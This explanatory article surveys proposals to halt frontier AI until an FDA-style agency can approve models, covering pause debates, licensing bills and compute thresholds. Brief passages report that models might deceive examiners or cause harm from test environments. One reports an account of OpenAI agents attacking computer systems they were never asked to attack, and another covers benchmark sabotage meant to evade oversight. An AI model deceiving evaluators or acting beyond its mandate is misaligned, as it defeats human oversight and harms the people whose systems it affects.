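# Pausing frontier AI until a regulator exists: the proposal for an FDA-style agency

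## The proposal and the terms it uses

A regulatory pause on frontier AI is a proposed halt on developing the most capable AI systems until a public regulator can review them. Governments would forbid developers to build models more capable than the best current ones, whereas ordinary calls for regulation leave developers free to continue while legislators work. During the halt, governments would set up an agency, which proponents usually compare to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the body that decides which medicines companies may sell. Once the agency was working, the halt would end and developers would apply to it for permission. It would quickly approve small systems and routine new uses of existing ones. It would examine new frontier models closely for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and could refuse them.

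### Where the proposal came from

The proposal for an agency is older than the call for a pause. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by a US research group that is often critical of the AI industry, dates proposals for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017. The call for a pause reached a wide public later, through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to human survival, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

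The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter listed new regulatory authorities for AI separately, among the things developers should help policymakers build "in parallel", along with the tracking of large stocks of computing power, a system of audits, and liability for harm. It therefore contained both halves of the later proposal but did not connect them. It set the length of the halt only in months, so the halt could have ended before any authority existed. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

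The six months ended in September 2023 without a halt. By then the institute was collecting its signatories' calls for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). That same month, the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, held its AI Pause Debate Week. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited means, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. The forum's index, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, dates essays by David Manheim, Thomas Larsen and Nora Belrose to 16 September. Manheim and Larsen wanted a regulator with the power to stop dangerous models, while Belrose opposed any pause.

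The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the week's debate on 10 October in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, leave smaller models alone or put them under an FDA-like agency, monitor advanced chips within their borders, and deny those chips to countries that did not join. Manheim wrote afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, and that many opponents were attacking a proposal that supporters had not made.

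### Alexander's five categories

Alexander sorts the opinions into a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause.

In a simple pause, AI companies stop frontier development for a fixed period, as the open letter proposed. The organisers could not find anyone to argue for it. Companies would probably spend the six months preparing their next large model, and chips would keep improving, so progress might jump when the pause ended (a problem known as compute overhang). Careful developers would also fall behind careless ones.

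In a surgical pause, the leading developers wait to halt until just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. They keep the pause shorter than their lead over rivals. In Alexander's half-joking example, if China is two years behind, the right length is 1.9999 years. One company could do this alone if it had a lead.

A regulatory pause ends when a working institution exists, rather than on a set date or when a competitor gets close. A total stop has no such condition, because its supporters see no review worth waiting for. They expect advanced systems to deceive any examiner, or to be dangerous even on the examiner's own computers. Others oppose any pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that advocates of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, and she expects one to make safety research worse by confining researchers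 to older models.

Alexander was willing to try a regulatory or a surgical pause. But people's opinions don't fit neatly into his categories. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, wrote to him that he had relied too much on opponents of a pause when he distinguished a mere pause from a regulatory one. She said most campaigners want a long halt, during which alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) might succeed or good rules might arrive, and which would keep people alive if neither happened. His list also has no separate category for people who want an approval agency without a halt first, although that is the most common form of the FDA comparison.

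### Models, compute and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Which models qualify changes as the field advances. GPT-4 did in March 2023, but it no longer does. Legislators need a more fixed definition. The closest category in the European Union's AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

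The usual way to draw the line is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A commentator whose text appears in the blog post *ai fragan vad gora* (2023) wanted developers to register, at minimum, every training run above a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the figure in that year's US executive order on AI. A chip that continuously performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Runs of that size require a great many chips, which officials can count. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and every year better methods produce more capable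 models with the same number of operations.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests directly whether a model can do something seriously harmful, so it can only take place once the model exists. Alexander's examples are attacking computers and spreading copies of itself. Other evaluations test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The AI Now Institute reprints testimony in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such tests to a US Senate subcommittee, along with a licensing agency and independent audits.

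A regulator can intervene at three points: before training, before the developer uses the finished model internally, and before release to the public. The open letter concerned training. Altman wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment "into the world". Markus Anderljung and colleagues, whom the AI Now Institute also quotes, would require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially to develop it as well". Strict premarket approval means that nobody may sell or release a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. This covers only release, so a developer could still train a model of any size and use it in-house, for example to write software, without approval. Alexander says some people fear that a model might do harm from inside a test environment. To prevent that, a regulator would need control at an earlier point, when it has far less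 evidence to judge.

### How the FDA approves a drug

Under federal law, a company may not ship a drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application to market it. A company that only wants to run trials therefore needs an exemption, which it requests through an investigational new drug application, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Process*. The application must contain animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and the plans for the trials, according to *Step 3* of the FDA's guide for patients. The agency has 30 days to review the application, and the trials may begin if it raises no objection. It rarely puts them on hold.

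Human drug trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests a drug on 20 to 100 people over several months to find tolerable doses and early side effects. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2, which lasts up to two years and involves as many as several hundred patients with the disease. About a third of those drugs advance to Phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data and should show whether the drug works. Between 25% and 30% of drugs pass it, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases.

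The company then files a new drug application with everything it knows about the drug, and the agency reviews a complete application in six to ten months, according to its *Step 4*. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018), reviewers ask whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the label is right and whether the factory can make the drug consistently. The FDA's case study *Drug Approval* allots six to seven years to clinical trials and only six to twelve months to the agency's review.

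The FDA has some discretion over how much evidence it requires. For decades it generally took the legal standard of "substantial evidence" to mean two good trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the default would now be one trial with confirming evidence, which the law had allowed since 1997. Makary, who leads the agency, has also offered one-month reviews of drugs that serve "national interests", according to WTTW's *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026).

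The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. The company may not advertise it for other uses, and it needs new permission to change the formula, label or strength. The agency acknowledges in *Step 5* that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety on the day of approval, so oversight continues for as long as the drug is on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems, and the agency can add warnings or close a factory.

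### What the AI proposals borrow

The AI proposals take over most of this sequence, though they differ among themselves on how much.

| Step in drug approval | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Ban on selling unapproved drugs | Ban on releasing unapproved frontier models |
| Permission to begin human trials | In some proposals, a licence to train a large model |
| Three phases of trials | Dangerous-capability evaluations and outside audits |
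| Review of the full application | Full review, with the power to refuse |
| Approval for a stated use | No settled counterpart |
| Monitoring after sale | Incident reports and the power to withdraw a licence |

The proposals keep the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. The gap in the table is serious, however. A trial can measure whether a drug treats a particular disease in particular patients, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications, and that identifying possible harms in advance may be intractable for the underlying model. The FDA also weighs harm against benefit, whereas most proposals for frontier models consider only danger.

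The AI proposals borrow the term "fast track" from the FDA but use it differently. The FDA's fast track speeds up drugs for serious conditions with no good treatment. In the AI proposals, it is a short form that exempts clearly low-risk systems from full review. An AI agency would therefore hold back powerful systems longest, even urgently needed ones of the kind the FDA might speed up.

### Four positions and three questions

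Simple and surgical pauses do not create a regulator, so the debate over an FDA-style agency has four positions: a halt until the agency is working, agency approval without a halt, a total stop, and neither a halt nor an agency.

Much of the disagreement is about whether tests can establish that a model is safe. If they cannot, an approval agency would have no reliable basis for its decisions, with or without a pause beforehand. The two sides also disagree about the record of drug and nuclear regulators, which one side cites as proof that review prevents disasters and the other as proof that it stifles an industry. A regulatory pause, unlike approval alone, also depends on whether companies and rival countries would comply, and whether governments would lift the pause once the regulator was ready.

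## The case for pausing until a regulator exists

A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, regardless of what has happened by then. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) expected that a six-month pause would only delay training runs that companies had already scheduled. He feared that even after a year's pause, development would resume as before and a dangerous system would arrive only slightly later.

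Supporters of a regulatory pause want it to last until companies must apply to officials who can examine a model and block its release. After a six-month pause, a company with a dangerous model may release it as before. A regulatory pause also has a definite purpose, because governments use the time to hire those officials and write their rules. A regulator may also outlast a simple ban. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander notes that many industries stay heavily regulated permanently and few people complain.

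This argument holds even if today's models aren't dangerous, as long as there is a real chance that a dangerous one will arrive before any regulator is ready for it. Larsen put the chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%, and he doubted that researchers would know how to control such a system in time. He cited a sketch in which Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic gave roughly 40% odds that AI safety would prove harder than the Apollo programme. Apollo took around a million person-years, and Larsen counted fewer than a thousand people working on AI safety.

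### Manheim's triggered ban

Manheim (2023) argued in *What's in a Pause?* that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, much less enforce one, and that a company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to its least responsible rivals. He therefore wanted an international agreement, but he thought national governments should act before they had negotiated one, much as people who disagree about whether a building is on fire might still install sprinklers.

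Officials would first find out who was building what. Developers of any system larger than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would register its training and intended uses, describe the training data and their methods for preventing misuse, and predict what the model would be able to do. Officials could then compare the prediction with the finished model. Programs that act largely on their own would need specific human oversight.

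Governments would also enforce existing laws. Stock market manipulation and incitement to violence are illegal with or without AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention obliges states to prevent anyone from developing such weapons. Manheim wanted legislators to specify whether the developer, the application maker or the user is responsible when somebody breaks the law with a model. Until they did, he would hold all three jointly liable, which would give companies a reason to help write clearer rules.

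The part of Manheim's September 2023 proposal that most resembles a pause is a ban with a delayed start. Every country would immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. That body could reject applications. Governments would have had about fifteen months to create it, and the ban would have started even if they failed. A developer that wanted to train a larger model would therefore have had to press for a regulator, instead of benefiting from the delay as developers usually do. No country had passed such a law when 2025 began. Legislators would also have needed a clearer size threshold, because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4.

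Much would stay legal under Manheim's plan:

- AI systems already in use
- academic research with existing models
- safety research, provided that it doesn't involve building dangerous systems
- new systems whose developers can reasonably show that the risk is low, although Manheim admitted that it was unclear how they would show this

He wanted standards that would sort future models into unacceptable, high-risk and low-risk. Governments would ban the unacceptable ones, require approval for the high-risk ones and let developers deploy the rest. Each ban would have no end date. The international body would include safety experts and would relax the rules for a type of system once those experts broadly agreed that it was safe enough.

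### Larsen's licensing agency

Larsen started with the United States alone. His team at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was drafting legislation for a federal agency, and he wanted the agency to see AI development clearly and be able to stop it.

The agency would license the most advanced systems. It would have to prevent anyone from creating smarter-than-human AI until people had the technical expertise to argue convincingly that it was safe. Because no single measure identifies dangerous models, Larsen suggested combining training compute, the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the cost of training and predictions of what the model could do. The agency could revise these criteria without waiting for Congress, and a short fast-track form would exempt clearly harmless systems.

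It would also track who owned the largest clusters of AI chips, so that nobody could build an advanced system in complete secrecy. Employees who reported dangerous work would have legal protection. Stricter export controls would cover more of the chips that American companies sold abroad.

The agency's emergency powers come closest to a pause. If one developer had a potentially catastrophic system, the agency could order that developer to stop. If the danger was great enough, the agency could halt the development, deployment and spread of all potentially dangerous systems. The President, and eventually Congress, would then confirm the halt. Ideally it would last until there were strong arguments that the systems were safe.

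Larsen expected the objection that the US government has a poor record of setting safety standards, and replied that federal rules had made cars much safer. To keep companies from capturing the agency, he proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules and a public-interest section that would point out dangers the agency had ignored. Its head would also have to report publicly on any disagreement with the independent judges who decided on licences.

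Zach Stein-Perlman, however, commented under Larsen's essay that the policy's effects depend enormously on the regulator. He thought the policy would be excellent if the regulator could tell safe training runs from dangerous ones, but not otherwise. He suspected that people who seemed to disagree about the policy often disagreed about how good the regulator would be.

### What they actually supported

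Neither Manheim nor Larsen called for a regulatory pause in September 2023, though commentators often cite them as advocates of one. Manheim wrote that there was no concrete proposal for a temporary or permanent pause that he could support. The proposals lacked clear criteria, the agreement of the necessary countries and companies, and a workable way to monitor anyone. He thought a voluntary six-month pause might be a useful signal or a smokescreen for companies that carried on as before and released their models slightly later. Larsen wrote, "I am not advocating for a pause right now." He wanted the world to build the capacity for a long one.

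The familiar version of the regulatory pause is partly Alexander's combination of proposals by Manheim and Larsen. Alexander credited Manheim with an FDA-like agency that would fast-track small systems, but the fast-track version was Larsen's idea. Manheim's essay mentions neither the FDA nor a fast track, and he modeled his method of sorting systems on the EU's AI Act. Alexander also changed how the halt would end. In his version, it lasts only until governments have set up the agency, whereas Manheim would keep the bans in place after the agency opens and developers can apply to it.

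Three years later, on 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill much closer to Alexander's version. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

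The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which the summary defines to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, this definition would cover many of the frontier models that the regulator is supposed to review, leaving few that it could approve.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a different kind of halt in March. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly lifted the freeze. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reported that one of the conditions was government review and approval of AI products. The freeze would end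 with a vote in Congress, possibly long before any agency could review a model.

### From statute to first approval

No government has yet carried out a regulatory pause, but these proposals suggest the order of events. A legislature first passes a statute that defines the models it covers, creates the agency and sets the conditions for ending the halt. The default ban then begins. Sanders and Casar would keep it in force while the new department is being built, whereas Manheim would have allowed more than a year of continued development before the ban began.

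Next, the agency needs to hire people who can run dangerous-capability evaluations, many of whom work for the companies it will regulate. It also needs secure computers and the right to inspect those companies. Sanders's bill would require companies that build advanced AI to get a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

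The agency then writes its first rules on what evidence developers must submit, which tests their models must undergo and which results will lead to a refusal. American agencies usually have to publish a draft and consider comments from the public, including the companies concerned. Once the rules are final, developers can apply for approval. The pause in the strict sense then ends, although the ban on unapproved models continues.

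The last step is to relax the rules for some types of system. Manheim left this to a growing consensus among experts. Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Larsen's essay, suggested raising the limit on computing power in steps and testing the models trained at each step before raising it again.

Scripps News reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would last until the agency was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. An incompetent agency could meet both conditions, so a rehearsal would provide better evidence that it was ready. The agency could review several models already on sale, including one to which outside researchers had secretly added a dangerous ability, to see whether its examiners found it. Two teams could judge the same application separately to show whether the result depended on who reviewed it. The government could also check whether the agency would uphold a refusal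 under pressure from the company.

Someone would still have to certify the result, and every obvious candidate has a drawback. The agency might declare itself ready too early under political pressure, or too late because its officials feared blame for a disaster. A President who disliked the halt could certify a weak agency, and Congress might never hold a vote. Larsen's emergency powers divide the decision to stop among the regulator, the President and Congress. A statute could similarly divide the decision to resume, for example by requiring both an independent auditor's report and a vote by a set date.

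### Set-up time and the speed of AI

The case for pausing until a regulator exists rests on how long it takes to set one up. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Enforcement took two years to begin even though the Act doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model.

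The American experience is similar. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, in July 2010. The bureau opened in July 2011, when it took over powers from older agencies. Its main rule on whether borrowers can afford a mortgage took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the statute.

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, and 2<sup>6</sup> is 64. If the best model could do an eight-hour task when the statute passed, the best model two years later could do a task of 512 hours, or about thirteen working weeks. The result depends heavily on both the set-up time and the rate of doubling:

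| Set-up time | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (the Bureau opens) | 8 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 2 years (EU enforcement begins) | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| 3½ years (the Bureau's mortgage rule binds lenders) | about 1,450 times | 64 times | 11 times |

In a related calculation, Larsen estimated in 2023 that the compute available to developers was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a dangerous system by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these trends narrow the gap about tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer with one hundredth of the necessary compute when a statute passed would have enough two years later, just as an agency on the EU's timetable gained its powers.

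Without a halt, the agency would design its first tests for models much weaker than those it would soon have to examine. Some of the stronger models would already have millions of users, and withdrawing a product is harder than refusing to approve a new one. Manheim feared that if governments waited for agreement about the risks before planning, it would be too late to respond. With a halt, the frontier would stay roughly where it was while the agency learned to examine it, although a compute overhang would still build up.

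This reasoning assumes that the trend will continue throughout the set-up period and that longer tasks mean greater danger. But task length is only loosely linked to danger. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and it might become dangerous after one doubling or not at all.

The calculation also assumes that the agency starts from nothing. Larsen suggested that it could begin as an office within an existing agency, and the U.S. Commerce Department already has an office that evaluates models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even without an AI regulator, the government has stopped models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If officials can already stop individual models, a country might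 not need a general halt while it builds a better system.

A halt starts only when the statute imposing it takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it entered into force. A ban written into that law would have covered the two years of set-up but not the negotiations before them. This is a good reason to prefer Manheim's approach, since legislators could pass a short triggered ban before they settled the design of the agency.

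### Recent calls for the ability to pause

Since 2025, several groups have asked for ways to slow or stop AI development without calling for an immediate halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty that would have to include the United States and China. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, would periodically audit models above a certain level of training compute during their development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused work on that model. The treaty would also require cloud companies to check their customers and report how much compute they used.

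Development would therefore continue by default while countries negotiated and while the institutes learned to do the audits. The proposal is also unclear about doubtful cases. Scholefield and colleagues say an institute should be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if it determines that the model does. An institute could easily reach neither conclusion. One of the plans they review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, is closer to a regulatory pause. It would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed, so the ban would end when the technology advanced rather than when an agency opened.

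On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter said that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

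The letter sets no date for a slowdown and doesn't ask for an agency that could refuse a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed it, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that its signatories were asking governments to prepare, but not yet to change the pace. The letter is also narrower than most pause proposals, because it concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. Fist and Khan, of the American think tank the Institute for Progress, put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They favour preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. The signatories' employers have their own reason to want government help, because no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*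 (2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

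Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators would check a company's practices and report incidents, whereas a regulator could refuse to approve a model. Dave Karpf objected to leaving so much to the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

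Amodei also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for research, but it has less force against a regulatory pause, because governments could have used those years to hire staff, write rules and learn where the chips were.

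Amodei moved closer to the idea of a regulator on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline for legislation included independent safety tests and government authority to block models that officials judged unsafe. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

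## Sorting systems into fast-track and full review

An agency that examined every AI system closely would be overwhelmed by applications for products like spam filters and film recommenders, so it needs a way to decide which systems should get only a brief review. Manheim named three classes of model (unacceptable, high-risk and low-risk) but left the criteria for telling them apart to future standards.

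Larsen would have preferred to license systems by the harm they could do, but he settled for rough indicators. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and people sometimes find ways to get more out of it after its release. His example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model reason step by step. The indicators would also catch harmless systems, so he added the fast-track form to spare them full review. He expected the form to cover the vast majority of recommender systems, self-driving software, weather models and image-recognition models.

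The better the form works, the more systems the agency can cover. In the comments under Larsen's essay, Stein-Perlman called the Center for AI Policy's original definition of frontier AI very broad, but he thought this would do little harm if officials quickly approved whatever was clearly safe. Another commenter, tommcgrath, didn't trust officials to do that. He expected either effective altruists or large technology companies to have far too much influence over the regulator.

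### The 2024 bill

In April 2024 the Center published a draft statute for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and the Center's summary, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists risk levels among the terms that the bill defines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through the bill section by section. He found four levels of concern:

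| Concern | Systems covered | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Final training run below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but outside the higher levels | Register the training plan in advance and test the model monthly |
| High | Abilities that could pose major security risks, or that are at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high | The agency defines these within 12 months | Follow deployment rules, due within 30 months |

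The bill uses compute, at least initially, to separate low-concern models from medium-concern ones, and tests to separate medium from high. If a medium-concern model scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, its developer must stop training and report the result, and the model then counts as high-concern. This gives developers a reason to want low scores. The bill makes deliberately sabotaging a benchmark a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz thought that too lenient, because such sabotage amounts to lying on an application.

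A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the learned values that make it work) and deployment. A fast-track form of less than two pages can replace the full application. The bill lists three of Larsen's examples (recommenders, self-driving cars and weather forecasting) and adds navigation, fraud detection, mineral prospecting, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

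Mowshowitz grew less confident as he read down the list. He thought the agency should consider what the underlying system can do more than what its maker intends to use it for. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, saw that a developer might exploit the exemption by training a model to predict supply and demand. Because supply and demand depend on almost everything, a model that predicts them well might acquire broad abilities while still being classified as narrow.

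In a full review, three randomly chosen human officials, called "AI judges", would have 60 days to score the application with help from private technical evaluators. For a training permit, the judges would consider whether the developer has a theory that predicts the model's capabilities and a plan for halting if the predictions fail. For deployment, they would look for evidence that the model reliably behaves as intended and that its developer can monitor it and shut it down. They would also consider the applicant's resources and reputation.

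Mowshowitz disliked the scoring because the bill doesn't set a pass mark. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could use reputation to shut out newcomers or punish a company that had annoyed them. He would have preferred more hard requirements, but he acknowledged that a company determined to get around fixed rules usually can, which is why the drafters wanted some room for judgement.

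He thought the appeals protected companies when they should protect the public. A refused company can go to an appeal board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to court. Criminal law gives defendants such chances because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake, but here the worse mistake is to approve a dangerous model. Robins noted, however, that a second official would have legal standing to challenge an agency head who wasn't cautious enough.

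Anyone can download and alter a model with open weights, and its developer can't monitor it or shut it down. By Mowshowitz's count, such models would fail five of eight deployment criteria. The bill nevertheless requires the judges to weigh the benefits of openness and forbids automatic refusals. He thought any high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal if the criteria meant anything. Despite these objections, he supported most of the bill's main ideas and called it thoughtful.

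### The 2025 bill

A year later the Center replaced this draft with the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new bill exempts both developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would examine the remaining systems and certify that their safeguards were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

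This would cover far fewer systems. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a billion dollars buys about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 700 times the amount at which the 2024 bill began to impose duties. The new bill also moves the decision later. The Center describes only permits for deployment, while the earlier draft also required one before training.

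Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, says the rewrite was meant to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. He reports that congressional staff responded to talk of a pause with blank stares but invited the Center back when it talked about mandatory audits. The Center still considered the bill ambitious for Congress, though *Model Legislation* also describes it as close to the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

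If the statute exempts narrow AI, developers of such systems don't have to file even a two-page form, so officials have no written claim to check. Under the 2024 bill, a developer who called a general-purpose model a forecasting tool would have had to do so in writing, and a false statement on the application would have been a crime.

### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants to turn national AI safety institutes into regulators. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a training licence for models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Licensed data centres would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

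The compute limit supports the limit on training runs, because a data centre just below it would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, a little over three years, to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten such data centres could do it in under four months if the developer managed to split the run between them. But about a hundred chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach the compute limit, so the agency would have to license many universities and medium-sized companies. American legislators have mostly left data centres alone. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while California's failed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply compute.

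Under ControlAI's version of the fast track, anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically if the application doesn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. The proposal doesn't define "significant". The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, raises a similar problem. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an official must decide what counts as a "substantial modification" under the bill.

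Some prohibitions, such as those on escaping a designated environment or improving other AI systems, would apply to models of any size. In theory, this closes a gap in the compute limits, because a small model with a forbidden ability would be illegal. Read literally, however, the ban on AI that improves AI would also prohibit engineers from using a model to correct their training code.

### What each dividing line misses

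The most common dividing line is training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and American bills usually set the figure at 10<sup>26</sup>. Either threshold will miss a small model with a dangerous speciality. For this reason, the 2023 US executive order set a much lower reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Training compute also excludes the computing power that customers use later, when they let a finished model work on a problem for longer.

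Legislators use company size mainly to spare small businesses. California puts its heavier duties on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in gross revenue. New York's legislature first applied its bill to developers that had spent more than $100 million on the compute to train frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the two tests could catch different companies. A start-up that had raised billions but had hardly any sales would escape California's heavier duties but meet New York's original test. The FRONTIER Act also reserves some duties, such as hiring an independent verifier, for "very large" developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

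Money is also a flawed measure of danger because developers can build a more capable model each year for the same sum, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A fixed exemption of $1 billion therefore covers increasingly capable models.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what the regulator cares about, but it can't help an official decide whether to allow a training run, and people disagree about whether the tests are good enough. An official can judge field of use before training, from a description of the system. This works well for a program that reads mammograms, but not for a general-purpose model, whose customers choose the field.

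Some legislators give officials discretion over which models to regulate. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly would let an official designate the models that need oversight, taking into account compute, cost, expected use and foreseeable risks, and sort them into tiers. The European Commission can likewise designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. This discretion catches more of the dangerous cases than a fixed threshold alone, but a developer can't be sure of its obligations until an official has decided.

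### Medical devices and approval by similarity

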